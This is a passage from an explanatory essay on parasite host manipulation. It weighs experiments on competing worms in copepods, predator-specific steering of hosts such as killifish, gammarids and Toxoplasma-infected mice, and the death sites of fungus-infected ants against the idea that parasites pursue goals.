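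The older worm was larger, so size could have explained this. In the second experiment, Hafer and Milinski therefore paired one older worm with two younger ones whose combined volume was about the same. The older worm still prevailed. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one, especially as only 18 copepods in the first experiment had a worm of each age. But the result was the same in the second experiment, which had 28 copepods with one worm of each age and 26 with two younger worms.

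Two worms of the same age had the same interest. While young, two worms suppressed the copepod's activity no more than one did, but once infective, they made it more active than a single worm did (*P* = 0.049 for pairs from day 0 and 0.026 for pairs from day 7). Hafer and Milinski call this cooperation. The evidence for cooperation is weaker than the evidence that older worms override younger ones, and two growing worms might also make a copepod hungrier, and so more active, without any manipulation.

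### Which worm should have prevailed?

A year before these results, Cézilly and colleagues had set out what theory predicted for such a conflict, and it was the opposite. A young worm that loses the conflict dies. An infective worm that loses merely has to wait. With more at stake, and with suppression supposedly easier to evolve than enhancement, the younger worm should prevail. Hafer collected the experiments that bear on this, including several on other species:

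| Host | Infective parasite | Younger parasite | Host carrying both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isopod | Thorny-headed worm | Same species | Like a host with only the infective worm |
| Gammarid | Thorny-headed worm | Same species | Close to a host with only the infective worm, perhaps slightly less altered |
| Copepod | Tapeworm | Same species, one or two | Like a host with only the infective worm |
| Copepod | Roundworm | Same species | Like a host with only the infective worm |
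| Copepod | Roundworm | Tapeworm | Like a host with only the infective worm |
| Copepod | Tapeworm | Roundworm | In between |

The younger parasite did not prevail in any of these cases. The isopods, relatives of the woodlouse, are the weakest case. Infective worms turn more than 80% of the isopod's body pale, but immature worms already turn about 40% of it pale. Because both make the body paler, an isopod carrying worms of both ages may just show the larger change.

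The prediction was wrong because it was based only on what each worm stood to lose. Knowing a parasite's goal lets us work out which outcome would be better for it, but not whether it can bring that outcome about. Hafer and Milinski suggest why young worms might not have evolved to resist. If copepods that carry an infective worm nearly always die before a second worm can mature, a young worm that resists leaves no more descendants than one that gives in. They compare the young worm to an ant enslaved by another species, which gains nothing by rebelling because it has no relatives in the nest to help. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it does not count as a successful prediction.

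Selection may also have had few chances to act, because copepods in the wild seldom carry two tapeworms. Cézilly and colleagues warn against judging those chances only by the number of doubly infected hosts. If one parasite infects 5% of hosts and another independently infects 20%, only 1% of hosts carry both. But 20% of the rarer parasites share a host with the more common one, compared with 5% of the more common parasites that share with the rarer one. The rarer parasite is therefore under more pressure to evolve a way of dealing with its rival.

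### A roundworm and a possible off switch

The last three rows of the table come from Hafer and Milinski (2016), in *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation*, who added the roundworm *Camallanus lacustris*. It becomes infective after about 11 days in a copepod, and until then it also needs its host to stay alive. They used the same simulated attack on 240 copepods in one experiment and 150 in another, and measured how active each copepod was and how long it took to start moving again.

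A young roundworm alone in a copepod made it much less active and slower to resume moving, and the effect was stronger than a young tapeworm's. Once the roundworm became infective, the copepod was slightly more active than an uninfected one, but the difference was significant on only some of the days. The protective drop in activity was again far larger than the rise that put the host at risk. Copepods with a single infective tapeworm were no more active than uninfected ones just after the attack, and they were less active 15 minutes later.

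An infective roundworm completely cancelled the effect of a younger parasite, either a roundworm or a tapeworm. An infective tapeworm only partly cancelled the effect of a young roundworm. Just after the attack, copepods with both of these parasites were more active than those with only the young roundworm, but less active than those with only the infective tapeworm. Hafer and Milinski link this to the roundworm being the stronger manipulator.

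They had called the cancelling "sabotage", which suggests an adaptation for defeating rivals, but they prefer a simpler explanation in which it is a side effect. A worm that has been suppressing its host's activity needs a way to stop when it becomes infective. If it stops by actively reversing its own effect, it will also undo the same effect produced by another worm in the host. Tapeworms and roundworms are only distantly related, but if both suppress activity in a similar way, a reversal by one could also cancel the other's effect. Nobody has identified the mechanism in either species.

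On this explanation, selection favoured the switch because it exposes the host at the right time, and the defeat of the younger worm is a by-product that benefits the older one. The older worm does not need to detect the other, because a worm that turns off suppression at a certain age, whether or not it is alone, would produce the same results. These results therefore give no reason to attribute beliefs to the older worm as well as a goal.

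### Does conflict separate goals from by-products?

Conflict between worms looks like a good test of treating parasites as if they had goals, because by-product explanations give less reason to expect one worm to cancel another's effect. If a young worm slowed its copepod only by making it ill, adding an older, larger worm should have left the copepod at least as ill and therefore still sluggish. But copepods with worms of both ages were not sluggish.

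Hunger is a better rival explanation. An older worm might leave a copepod hungry and restless enough to offset the lethargy caused by a younger one. But then the combined effect should usually fall between the effects of each worm alone, and a single older worm should make a copepod more active than normal, which it did not. Hafer and Milinski also cite evidence that the tapeworm does not seem to deplete a copepod's resources, and that food supply does not seem to affect the manipulation directly.

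The test can also count against manipulation. Sticklebacks carrying an infective tapeworm took more risks when a younger one was added, and Hafer and Milinski (2015) concluded in *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism* that the worms were only making the fish hungry. Since one version of the test supported manipulation and another counted against it, the method doesn't simply confirm what researchers hope to find.

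One by-product explanation is still possible. Copepods might become sluggish as part of their own response to a new infection, and the response might fade after about ten days. If an earlier infection weakens their response to a later one, the second worm would have little effect, as in the experiments. This would also explain why two young worms are no more suppressive than one, if a single worm is enough to trigger the full response. Hafer and Milinski object that a stress response would have to switch off precisely when the parasite became infective. That would be quite a coincidence, but they also report that a first infection with a closely related tapeworm makes copepods less susceptible to a second, and that nobody knows whether the manipulation is connected with the immune system.

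As Hafer notes, the infective worm had always arrived first, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of being infective from that of arriving early. It would help to test a parasite that arrived second but matured sooner. This parasite should start to override the other worm as soon as it matures if infectivity is what matters, but not if order of arrival is. Conflict between worms is therefore a good test against explanations based on damage or hunger, but a weaker one against an explanation based on the host's own defences.

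Answering this question also requires experiments. Thomas, Fauchier and Lafferty (2002) studied gammarids infected with a fluke that needs a bird to eat them and, in some cases, with a roundworm that would die if a bird ate the host. Infected gammarids that behaved normally tended to carry more roundworms, as if the roundworms had cancelled the fluke's manipulation to save themselves. But removing the roundworms did not bring the manipulation back, and adding roundworms to manipulated gammarids did not stop it, so sabotage apparently did not cause the pattern.

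A similar case has not yet been tested with that kind of experiment. Some gammarids carry a single-celled parasite that passes from mother to offspring and so depends on the mother's survival. Gammarids infected with a thorny-headed worm that needs a bird normally move up in the water, but those with both parasites stay about as low as those with the single-celled parasite alone. Cézilly and colleagues add that the single-celled parasite counteracts this worm, which castrates three quarters of the females it infects, but not another worm that reduces their fertility only moderately. This difference fits the goal well. However, the gammarids were naturally infected, as they were in the case of the roundworm's apparent sabotage.

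### Parasites that leave the work to others

Parasites that want the same thing can still be at odds over who pays for it. If one worm gets the host eaten, every infective worm inside arrives in the next host, including those that did nothing. Vickery and Poulin (2009), in *The evolution of host manipulation by parasites*, used game theory to work out how much effort a parasite should make when others can ride free. They give a parasite's fitness as

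*W* = (1 − *x* − *N*/*K*)(*p*₀ + *bNx̄*).

Here *x* is the share of its future reproduction that a parasite gives up to manipulate the host, and *x̄* is the average share among the *N* parasites in that host. The chance of transmission without manipulation is *p*₀, and *b* is how much each unit of effort adds to it. *N*/*K* is the loss from competition for the host's resources, which is smaller when *K* is large. A parasite's own effort thus reduces its future reproduction, while the effort of every parasite in the host raises its chance of transmission.

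Vickery and Poulin then look for an effort that no rare mutant could beat if all the parasites adopted it. If *r* is the average relatedness of the parasites and *R* stands for 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*, that effort is

*x*\* = [*R*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *p*₀/*b*] / (*N* + *R*),

provided that this is above zero. Take the case in which parasites do not compete and never reach the next host without manipulation. A lone parasite should then give up half of its reproduction. Ten unrelated parasites should give up only a eleventh each, though their combined effort is still greater than the lone parasite's. Ten members of a clone should again give up half each, because each one's effort benefits copies of its own genes.

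If the parasites do compete, the best level of effort falls, and above a certain number of parasites it reaches zero. A parasite can still benefit from manipulating the host when others free-ride. Vickery and Poulin obtained similar results from four other models of competition, but all of them add the losses from effort and from competition. When Vickery and Poulin multiplied the two losses instead, competition had no effect on the best level of effort. The predicted effect of relatedness is therefore more secure than that of competition, at least until someone measures how the losses combine.

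Selection can adapt the parasites to the average number in a host, so they don't need to count each other. But under the model, an observer can't predict how strongly a host will change just from knowing that "the worm wants its host eaten". The observer also needs to know how many worms there are, how closely they are related, and how likely the host is to be eaten anyway.

In the lancet fluke, one larva makes the entire sacrifice. Vickery and Poulin think all the larvae in an ant very likely belong to a single clone, which would make the sacrifice easy to explain, but they note that nobody had confirmed this genetically. They assume in their model that parasites share the sacrifice equally, but suggest that the model might still apply if chance decides which larva ends up in the ant's head, because every larva entering the ant would then have the same chance of being sacrificed.

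Free riding seems an obvious strategy for a parasite, so biologists have looked for it, with mixed results. Larvae of the fluke *Curtuteria australis* settle in the foot of a New Zealand cockle and need a shorebird to eat the cockle. Only larvae at the tip of the foot stop the cockle from burrowing, and fish often bite off the tip, killing the larvae there. New larvae still go to the tip when the cockle is already infected, even though they could settle somewhere safer and rely on the others to stop it from burrowing. This may be because it takes a minimum number of larvae at the tip to keep the cockle on the surface.

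A second kind of fluke often occurs in the same cockles and needs the same birds, but does not affect the cockles' burrowing. Researchers suspected that it sought out cockles already stranded on the surface. When they forced some cockles to stay on the surface and others to stay buried, the fluke infected both groups equally readily.

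## Does the goal predict which predator eats the host?

If we treat a worm that matures only in ducks as wanting to reach one, we would predict that it will steer its host towards ducks and away from other predators, such as fish. We would have no reason to expect this if the worm simply made its host ill.

Under the strict version of the prediction, infection should not increase the host's risk from dead-end predators, in which the parasite dies. Jacquin and colleagues use a looser version, under which a manipulation counts as specific if it raises predation by the next host more than predation by other animals. A parasite could meet this looser standard even if infection made its host much more likely to be eaten by a dead-end predator.

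### A fluke that sends killifish to birds

The fluke *Euhaplorchis californiensis* breeds in fish-eating birds in the salt marshes of southern California. Its eggs infect a snail, and larvae from the snail settle on the brain of the California killifish, often more than a thousand per fish. Lafferty and Morris (1996), in *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation*, compared infected killifish from one marsh with uninfected killifish from a marsh without the snail. They counted conspicuous acts, such as dashing to the surface or rolling over so that one side flashed, without knowing which fish were infected. Infected fish averaged 21 such acts in half an hour, compared with 5.3 for uninfected fish.

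They then stocked two pens in a lagoon, each with 95 infected and 53 uninfected fish, and covered one with netting to keep birds out. After 20 days they subtracted the few losses in the netted pen from those in the open one, and estimated that birds had eaten 47 of 91 infected fish but only 1 of 50 uninfected ones. Infected fish became scarcer as the birds fed, so these proportions understate the difference. In a simulation that allowed for this, infected fish had 31 times the risk of being eaten, or 10 times under a more cautious assumption about background deaths. Lafferty and Kuris (2012) call this perhaps the strongest effect on record, and cite a review of eight earlier studies in which parasites raised predation by factors of 1.62 to 7.5.

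The two groups of fish came from different places, which might explain some of the difference. But among the infected fish, all from one marsh, birds took 37 of the 46 with the most larvae and 10 of the 45 with fewer.

The experiment supports the prediction that the right predator will eat more infected hosts. It doesn't show that the fluke steers its host to that predator in particular, because there was no dead-end predator to compare. Lafferty and Morris note that these estuaries typically have no fish big enough to eat killifish of the size they used. A fluke that made its host easier for everything to catch would have produced the same result.

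A later experiment confirmed that infection causes conspicuous behaviour, but found a smaller effect. Weinersmith, Nadler and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Infections with Euhaplorchis californiensis and a Small Cyathocotylid Increase Conspicuous Behaviors*, raised killifish from eggs and exposed them to the fluke 52 times over several months, as would happen in a marsh. Averaged over all measures, infection raised conspicuous behaviour 1.8-fold. The total number of conspicuous acts rose only 1.4-fold, compared with fourfold in 1996, and the evidence for even that rise was weak. A second fluke, which lives in muscle rather than on the brain, had an average effect of 2.5-fold.

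### Putting the host in the right place

A better test of steering needs both predators the parasite can live in and predators it can't. The thorny-headed worm *Polymorphus minutus* develops in gammarids and matures in ducks and other waterbirds. Uninfected gammarids shelter near the river bottom, while infected ones tend to cling to floating material. In *A manipulative parasite increasing an antipredator response decreases its vulnerability to a nonhost predator*, Médoc and colleagues (2009) offered infected and uninfected gammarids to sticklebacks, in which the worm cannot live. When the tank had refuges near the surface, the sticklebacks ate fewer infected gammarids than uninfected ones.

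This is what the strict version predicts. All the gammarids moved to the refuges and up towards the surface when they smelled predation, but infected ones responded more strongly. The worm therefore seems to have strengthened a defence that gammarids already had.

Jacquin and colleagues asked whether the worm's effect depends on which predator is near. If the worm had evolved to tell predators apart, infected gammarids might avoid the smell of fish but approach the smell of ducks, and ducks might eat more of them when fish were present. A simpler possibility was that the worm changes its host's behaviour in the same way regardless of the predator.

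The results favoured the simpler possibility. In a tank with two arms, one carrying scented water, infected gammarids avoided the smell of mallards as much as uninfected ones did, and both avoided it more than the smell of fish. Infected gammarids stayed higher in the water than uninfected ones, but neither smell changed this. In larger tanks built to resemble a riverbank, about 49% of infected gammarids were near the surface, compared with 18% of uninfected ones. Mallards ate a disproportionate number of infected gammarids, and caged fish in the water made no difference. Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge that the signal from the caged fish may have been too weak to have an effect.

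They also gave mallards infected and uninfected gammarids in dishes of water only about a centimetre deep, where none could be higher than another. The mallards showed no significant bias towards infected ones, so the gammarids' height in the water probably explains why ducks catch more of them. It may also explain why sticklebacks caught fewer, because a gammarid at the surface is out of reach of fish that feed near the bottom. One change in position can therefore make ducks more likely to eat the host and fish less likely to, without affecting how the gammarid responds to particular predators. The goal correctly predicted that ducks would eat more infected gammarids, but it would have been wrong to also expect the worm to make its host fear fish and approach ducks.

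The time of day when a host is exposed can also affect which predator eats it. *How cunning is the puppet-master?* (Svensson, Eghbal and colleagues, 2022) describes Levri's research on New Zealand mud snails infected with a fluke. The snails climb to the tops of rocks when the birds the fluke needs are feeding, and retreat when fish are feeding.

### Fish that lose their fear

Svensson and colleagues tested sticklebacks carrying *Schistocephalus solidus*, the tapeworm from the copepod experiments, which next has to reach a bird. They predicted that infected sticklebacks would react less to simulated attacks but respond normally in situations that imitated predatory fish. They caught sticklebacks in the Baltic Sea and tested 56 of them by dropping a board towards them from above, like a striking bird, and by opening out a board at the side of the tank.

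| Attack | Uninfected fish that fled | Infected fish that fled |
|---|---|---|
| From above | 100% | 67% |
| From the side | 60% | 46% |

Only the difference for attacks from above was statistically significant. This suggests that the tapeworm steers fish towards birds, but Svensson and colleagues are cautious, partly because cormorants and other diving birds also attack from the side. They therefore added the smell of perch, a cue that could come only from a dead-end predator. Frightened sticklebacks raise the spines on their backs. Infected fish raised theirs more when they smelled perch, but the increase was much smaller than in uninfected fish, so the strict prediction failed. Other researchers have found signs that wild salmon, in which the tapeworm also dies, eat disproportionately many infected sticklebacks.

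Infected fish left shelter sooner and explored more, so sluggishness alone does not explain their loss of fear. They were also just as bold after a full meal, so hunger does not seem to explain it either. This conflicts with Hafer and Milinski's conclusion that the worm only makes sticklebacks hungry, but it does not settle the question. The feeding test included only seven uninfected fish, and Svensson and colleagues starved fish for one day, whereas Hafer and Milinski starved theirs for three.

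Svensson and colleagues suggest that general fearlessness may be enough if infected fish also move into shallow water, where herons and gulls hunt and large perch and cod seldom do. Of the sticklebacks they netted, 71% of the 165 from the shore had the tapeworm, and none of the 125 from 200 metres out did. This fits their idea, but the fish at the shore could have become infected there. The lack of small, recent worms makes that less likely, and other researchers have found that infected sticklebacks prefer warmer or shallower water. If the suggestion is right, the tapeworm resembles *Polymorphus* in reaching the right predator by changing where the host goes rather than which predators it fears.

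The eye fluke *Diplostomum pseudospathaceum*, which lives in the lenses of fish and needs a bird to eat them, may be more selective. Earlier research suggested that it made fish easier prey for birds but not for other fish. In *Behavioural mechanisms underlying ‘specific’ host manipulation by a trophically transmitted parasite*, Seppälä, Karvonen and Valtonen (2012) therefore predicted that the fluke would not change the behaviour that protects trout from predatory fish, or would change it in ways that cancelled out. They measured activity, use of shelter and escape from underwater attacks, and found no effect on any of them.

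The prediction came before the data and turned out to be correct, but the evidence for it is a failure to find an effect. Eye damage could also explain the pattern. The fluke clouds the trout's lens, and a trout that sees badly might miss a bird overhead but still feel the water move when a fish attacks.

### Hosts that become easier prey for everything

The thorny-headed worm *Acanthocephalus lucii* passes from isopods to perch, and it changes the isopods' colour and hiding behaviour. In *Host manipulation by parasites in the world of dead-end predators*, Seppälä and colleagues (2008) offered infected and uninfected isopods to perch and to dragonfly larvae, in which the worm dies. Both predators ate more of the infected isopods, contrary to the strict prediction. But infection raised the risk from perch more than the risk from dragonfly larvae, which fits the looser prediction.

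The New Zealand cockles that a fluke keeps from burrowing are a harder case, because fish bite off the tips of their feet, along with the fluke larvae inside. Mouritsen and Poulin (2003), in *Parasite-induced trophic facilitation exploited by a non-host predator*, measured this loss to the flukes. In one bay, 83% of cockles on the surface had fresh bites, compared with 14% of buried ones. An underwater camera helped identify the fish as a wrasse.

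Mouritsen and Poulin estimated how many larvae the missing tissue had held, given that larvae are about four times as dense at the tip of the foot as elsewhere in it. They calculated that fish had removed 17.1% of the larvae that originally infected the surfaced cockles. They also estimated that only 2.5% of the larvae in such cockles reach a bird, the fluke's supposed goal, so about seven times as many end up in a fish.

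The manipulation may still help the larva despite that ratio, because a larva that left its cockle buried might do even worse. *The true cost of host manipulation by parasites* (Poulin, Fredensborg and colleagues, 2005) describes two field experiments in which birds ate surfaced cockles five to seven times as often as buried ones. But an observer who expected the fluke to avoid dead-end predators would have been badly wrong about what happens to most of the larvae that predators eat.

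### *Toxoplasma* and the smell of cats

The best-known example of steering is the single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*. It reproduces sexually only in the gut of cats and their relatives, but it can infect almost any warm-blooded animal and forms long-lasting cysts in the brain and muscles. Rodents normally avoid the smell of cats. *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* (Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald, 2000) reported that infected rats lost this aversion and that some even seemed drawn to the smell. Several later studies also found a weaker aversion in infected rodents. The parasite seemed to have changed its host's response to the predator it needs for sexual reproduction.

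Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, tested this in male mice five to ten weeks after infection. They first gave each mouse a choice between a hiding place and an exposed compartment containing bobcat urine. Uninfected mice varied in their response, while infected ones were clearly attracted. This test alone would have confirmed the famous result.

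They then used an arena with four compartments, which held the mouse's own smell and the smells of a bobcat, a fox and a guinea pig. Uninfected mice spent most of their time near their own smell. Infected mice left it more readily, but they went to the fox and guinea-pig smells and showed no particular attraction to the bobcat's. In another test, mice could hide or enter a compartment with an anaesthetized rat, which also preys on mice. Uninfected mice stayed hidden, while infected mice were more willing to come out. Infected mice also spent more time on the exposed arms of a raised maze and readily touched an experimenter's hand.

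So the mice had lost much of their fear in general. They really were attracted to bobcat urine in the first test, but the attraction seemed specific to cats only because the test included no other predator. The fox results contradict the goal slightly less than they appear to, because a fox can become infected by eating a mouse and could then pass the parasite to a cat that ate it. But cats seldom eat foxes, so the parasite would still have little chance of completing its life cycle.

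Boillat and colleagues also found that the more cysts a mouse had in its brain, the more it explored and the less time it spent near its own smell. Levels of interferon gamma, a signal the immune system uses to promote inflammation, followed the same pattern. Mice infected with mutant parasites that formed few cysts behaved normally or almost normally. The cysts were scattered through the brain, most densely in the cortex, and were not concentrated in the regions that process fear of predators. Boillat and colleagues think the changes in behavior may well be side effects of inflammation rather than of interference with one circuit.

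These are mostly correlations. The mice with many cysts also had more inflammation and had received more of the proteins that the parasite releases into cells, and the experiment could not fully separate the effects of the three. Another parasite, *Eimeria vermiformis*, strengthens the case for a side effect. Mice infected with it also avoid predators less, even though it lives in the gut, needs no second host, and gains nothing if a predator eats the mouse.

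Even so, Boillat and colleagues call the effect of *Toxoplasma* "non-specific but adaptive manipulation", arguing that a general loss of fear may still bring the parasite to a cat. The older account also persists in a 2026 meta-analysis, *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, which lists mice drawn to the scent of cat urine among its opening examples.

### When unspecific manipulation pays

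In *Host manipulation as a parasite transmission strategy when manipulation is exploited by non-host predators*, Seppälä and Jokela (2008) use a model to show that a parasite could benefit from exposing its host to every predator at once. Such manipulation must greatly increase the host's overall risk of predation, which is easiest where that risk is low to begin with. Where predators already eat most hosts, manipulation must be more specific to benefit the parasite.

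A simple formula shows why. Suppose that suitable predators eat hosts at a rate *h*, that dead-end predators eat them at a rate *d*, and that hosts die of everything else, such as disease or cold, at a rate *m*. The chance that an infective parasite reaches its next host is

*h* / (*h* + *d* + *m*).

The corresponding fraction in the previous section combined dead-end predators and all other causes of death into a single rate. Separating them matters because a reckless host meets more predators of both kinds but does not necessarily catch more diseases. This table uses invented rates to show what happens when manipulation makes both *h* and *d* five times higher.

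| Invented setting | *h* | *d* | *m* | Chance without manipulation | Chance with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators rare | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 10% | 23% |
| Predators common | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 32% | 33% |

In both settings, two out of three predators that might eat the host are the wrong kind. However reckless the host becomes, the parasite's chance can't exceed *h*/(*h* + *d*), which is one third. The manipulation more than doubles the parasite's chance where predators are rare, because most parasites would otherwise die in hosts that were never eaten, but it adds almost nothing where predators are common, because few parasites die that way. The formula leaves out the manipulation's drawbacks for the parasite, which might outweigh a rise of one percentage point.

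Manipulation can even pay when it favours the wrong predator. If it multiplies *h* by *a* and *d* by *b*, the parasite's chance goes up whenever

(*a* − 1)*m* > (*b* − *a*)*d*.

With *a* = 5, the parasite still gains if the risk from dead-end predators rises less than 19-fold in the first setting, or less than 5.2-fold in the second. So the goal of reaching a particular predator does not by itself imply that the parasite will avoid the others. How selective it should be also depends on what else kills the host.

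For example, birds take surfaced cockles about six times as often as buried ones, so *a* is roughly 6. Mouritsen and Poulin's figures for fresh bites imply that an average surfaced cockle was missing about 18% of its foot and a buried one about 0.7%, which would make *b* about 26. The condition then becomes 5*m* > 20*d*, so manipulation benefits the parasite only if a larva in a buried cockle is more than four times as likely to die of other causes as to end up in a fish.

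This rough calculation may exaggerate *b*. About two fifths of the cockles in both positions had regrown tissue, so fish must have bitten many of the buried ones in the past. Mouritsen and Poulin reach a similar conclusion by considering the birds. If the birds eat mainly cockles, selection should act against the manipulation, presumably because the birds would find many buried cockles anyway. If they eat mostly other prey and take stranded cockles as an easy extra, the manipulation can be a risky strategy with a high return. Both feeding habits occur in the wild.

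### Do costs rescue the goal, or let it fit anything?

Biologists can reasonably consider the drawbacks of manipulating a host as well as the benefits. Kuziel's model of the lancet fluke already implied that a parasite should not do everything that could help it reach its next host, and precise control of a host's fears might be hard to evolve or take a lot of resources to maintain. The problem is that a biologist can add these drawbacks after seeing the result. If infected hosts avoid dead-end predators, the biologist can say that the parasite is steering them, and if they don't, that the drawbacks of steering outweighed the benefits. The attributed goal then fits both results, so it doesn't predict which one will occur.

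Researchers proposed several of the explanations above only after seeing their results. Svensson and colleagues predicted that infected sticklebacks would keep their fear of fish. When they found otherwise, they proposed that shallow water makes that fear unnecessary. Weinersmith and colleagues give several possible reasons for the weaker effect in their killifish. One is that their fish averaged only 2.2 cm in length, compared with about 6 cm in 1996, and were small enough for predatory fish to swallow. The fluke might limit its effect until its host is too big for those predators. That timing would suit the fluke's goal, but the explanation counts a disappointing result as further evidence of the goal without any new observation.

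The formula offers some protection because researchers can measure *h*, *d* and *m* before they look at how infected hosts behave. It would count against the goal if a parasite lowered its own chance of transmission in the surroundings where it evolved, or if manipulation were no more selective where dead-end predators eat many hosts than where they eat few. *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* pools data on parasitic worms to test more broadly whether predation pressure shapes manipulation.

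A favourable result from the formula would not by itself establish the goal. A parasite that merely inflamed its host's brain could also make the host reckless, and so raise its own chance of transmission, without selection having favoured the effect. Once biologists allow that manipulation need not be specific, the predator's identity no longer distinguishes manipulation from damage, so they need other evidence. For the tapeworm in sticklebacks, that evidence is mainly timing, because fish lose their fear at about the stage when the worm can infect a bird. For *Toxoplasma*, it would help to know whether the loss of fear is greater than equally severe inflammation from other causes would produce, because if it isn't, the parasite's goal adds nothing to the prediction.

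Researchers could also test the explanation for the killifish directly by infecting fish of several sizes with the same number of larvae per gram and comparing their behaviour. If the fluke alters its host's behaviour less while predatory fish are a danger, conspicuous behaviour should rise sharply at about the size at which killifish become too big for those fish to swallow. Weinersmith and colleagues also suggest that the fluke mainly affects killifish when a predator frightens them, since their own fish were undisturbed and the fish in the 1996 study probably were disturbed. In that case, a simulated attack should cause conspicuous behaviour in both small and large fish.

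## Does wanting spores dispersed predict where and when an infected insect dies?

Some parasites change their host's behaviour without needing the host to be eaten. Some fungi, for example, kill the insects they infect, grow out of the corpses and release spores that infect more insects of the same kind. Some places are much better than others for the fungus if its host dies there. If we treat the fungus as wanting its spores to reach new hosts, we should be able to predict where and when infected insects will die.

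Most of the evidence comes from two fungi. *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis*, really a group of closely related species, infects carpenter ants and their relatives. Two or three weeks after infection, the ant climbs a plant, bites into it and dies with its jaws locked. A stalk then grows from the back of its head and shoots spores onto the ground. *Entomophthora muscae* infects flies. An infected fly glues itself to a surface by its mouthparts, raises its wings and dies. The fungus soon shoots spores from the fly's body.

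### What the fungus needs from a corpse

The ant fungus reproduces only after its host is dead. According to Andersen, Gerritsma and colleagues (2009), in *The Life of a Dead Ant*, it develops inside the corpse for at least two weeks before it can reproduce sexually, and its heavy spores then land within about a square metre below. Several predictions follow from its life cycle:

- The ant should die outside its nest, because ants quickly remove dead nestmates.
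- It should die somewhere cool and humid enough for the fungus to grow for weeks.
- It should be firmly attached, and far enough above the ground for the spores to spread as they fall.
- Other ants of the host species should regularly walk underneath.
- The hour of death should matter little for the ant fungus, which releases its spores weeks later, but it should matter for the fly fungus.

The bite can't now count as a successful prediction, because Alfred Russel Wallace saw ants killed by these fungi in 1859. Researchers could still predict what would happen to a corpse in a different place, or how the behaviour would differ between forests.

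### Death outside the nest

Araujo and Hughes (2019) give the usual explanation that infected ants leave the nest because the colony's collective defences against disease stop the fungus from spreading inside. Loreto, Elliot and colleagues (2014), in *Long-Term Disease Dynamics for a Specialized Parasite of Ant Societies*, tested whether the fungus could grow there at all. They buried 28 Brazilian carpenter ants that the fungus had recently killed, 14 in a nest with live ants and 14 in an abandoned nest.

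After ten days, none of the 28 corpses had grown a normal stalk. Nine corpses had vanished from the occupied nest, probably because the live ants had broken them up. In the abandoned nest, eight corpses showed no growth and six had short, corkscrew-shaped stalks that could not have released spores. In the forest outside, Loreto and colleagues found 248 corpses with stalks at various stages of growth.

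The prediction was therefore right, but the usual reason for it is incomplete, since the fungus also failed in the abandoned nest, where no ants could attack it. Loreto and colleagues suggest that the stalk lacked room or that the climate inside a nest is unsuitable. They used only one nest of each kind, so something peculiar to the abandoned nest might also have caused the failure there.

Leaving the nest is weak evidence of the fungus's goal. Ants infected with *Metarhizium*, a fungus that attacks many kinds of insect, may also isolate themselves before they die, which could protect the colony. The bite is harder to explain as a defence. Healthy ants of the Thai host species don't bite leaves, and once an infected ant has left the nest, biting one doesn't obviously protect the colony any further.

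### Why 25 centimetres?

Andersen and colleagues measured 51 dead *Camponotus leonardi* ants in a Thai forest. This species is the fungus's main host there and nests high in the canopy. All the dead ants hung from the undersides of leaves, at a mean height of 25.2 cm above the ground, and 98% had bitten a vein. They tended to be on the north-north-west side of the plant.

Andersen and colleagues proposed that the fungus brings its host to a place where it grows best, and they tested this by moving freshly killed ants. They put 16 on the ground, where 14 disappeared within a day. The fungus grew abnormally on the other two, which had also disappeared by the fifth day. They raised another seven, still attached to their leaves, to a sheltered platform 15 metres up. None of these disappeared, but the fungus grew abnormally, stopped growing after two weeks and never produced a stalk.

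This is good evidence that the forest floor and the canopy are bad places for the fungus. It would be stronger if the researchers had also moved some corpses to new leaves at the usual height, to check that moving them did no harm. Loreto and colleagues say they routinely handle such corpses without affecting the fungus, which makes this less of a worry.

The experiment doesn't show that 25 cm is the best height. Let *G*(*z*) be the chance that the fungus matures at height *z*, *S*(*z*) the chance that the corpse stays in place long enough, and *H*(*z*) the number of new hosts that its spores would then infect. The height that best serves the goal is the one at which

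*G*(*z*) × *S*(*z*) × *H*(*z*)

is greatest. Andersen and colleagues showed that this product is close to zero on the ground and at 15 metres, but they tested nothing in between. Their weather readings don't single out 25 cm either, because the air was cool and humid up to about a metre.

The height at which infected ants die also varies more than the usual figure of 25.2 ± 2.5 cm suggests. The 2.5 cm is the uncertainty in the mean, while the heights of individual ants had a standard deviation of about 18 cm. In Taiwan, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) found the main host at a mean height of 123 cm and six other host species at means ranging from 132 to 185 cm, as reported in *Evaluating the tradeoffs of a generalist parasitoid fungus, Ophiocordyceps unilateralis*. The goal of dispersing spores predicts a humid place off the ground, but researchers had to measure the exact height, and they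 still can't explain which side of the plant the ants die on.

### How the ants get there

The Thai ants' behavior is much less orderly than one might imagine from the idea that the fungus wants its ant to die 25 cm up. They don't simply come down from the canopy and stop at the right height. Their behavior also differs from the account in *Mind Control*, where Libersat, Kaiser and Emanuel (2018) write that the fungus makes the ant climb to the top of a tree or plant.

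Hughes, Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, predicted that the ants' behaviour before the bite would help bring them to the right zone. The researchers found infected ants walking alone on low plants in the morning and watched 12 of them for more than 20 hours in total. The ants wandered with no apparent direction and had repeated convulsions, which often made them fall to the ground. After each fall they climbed another small plant. They crossed an average of 99 leaves before biting one, always within three metres of where the observers had first seen them. Healthy ants placed on the ground walked to a tree and headed back towards the canopy, typically within half an hour.

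Hughes and colleagues found no sign that infected ants measured their height or compared leaves. The falls kept the ants near the ground, they climbed a little way up small plants, and then they bit. The height of the corpse therefore results from several behaviours, none of which needs to be aimed at a height. Hughes and colleagues think that the fungus causes the convulsions and that their function is to stop the ants from returning to the canopy. That is plausible, but the convulsions could also be a symptom of a fatal infection and help the fungus only by chance.

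Watching live ants would also reveal deaths on the ground, which a later survey would mostly miss because corpses there vanish within a day. In Thailand, every infected ant that the observers followed to the end bit a leaf, so the loss of corpses from the ground can't fully explain why surveys find them on leaves. *Natural history and ecological effects* (2023), a long-term field study of a related fungus in Florida, raises a similar question about light, since infected ants may choose well-lit places or their corpses may last longer there.

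### Do the corpses hang over other ants?

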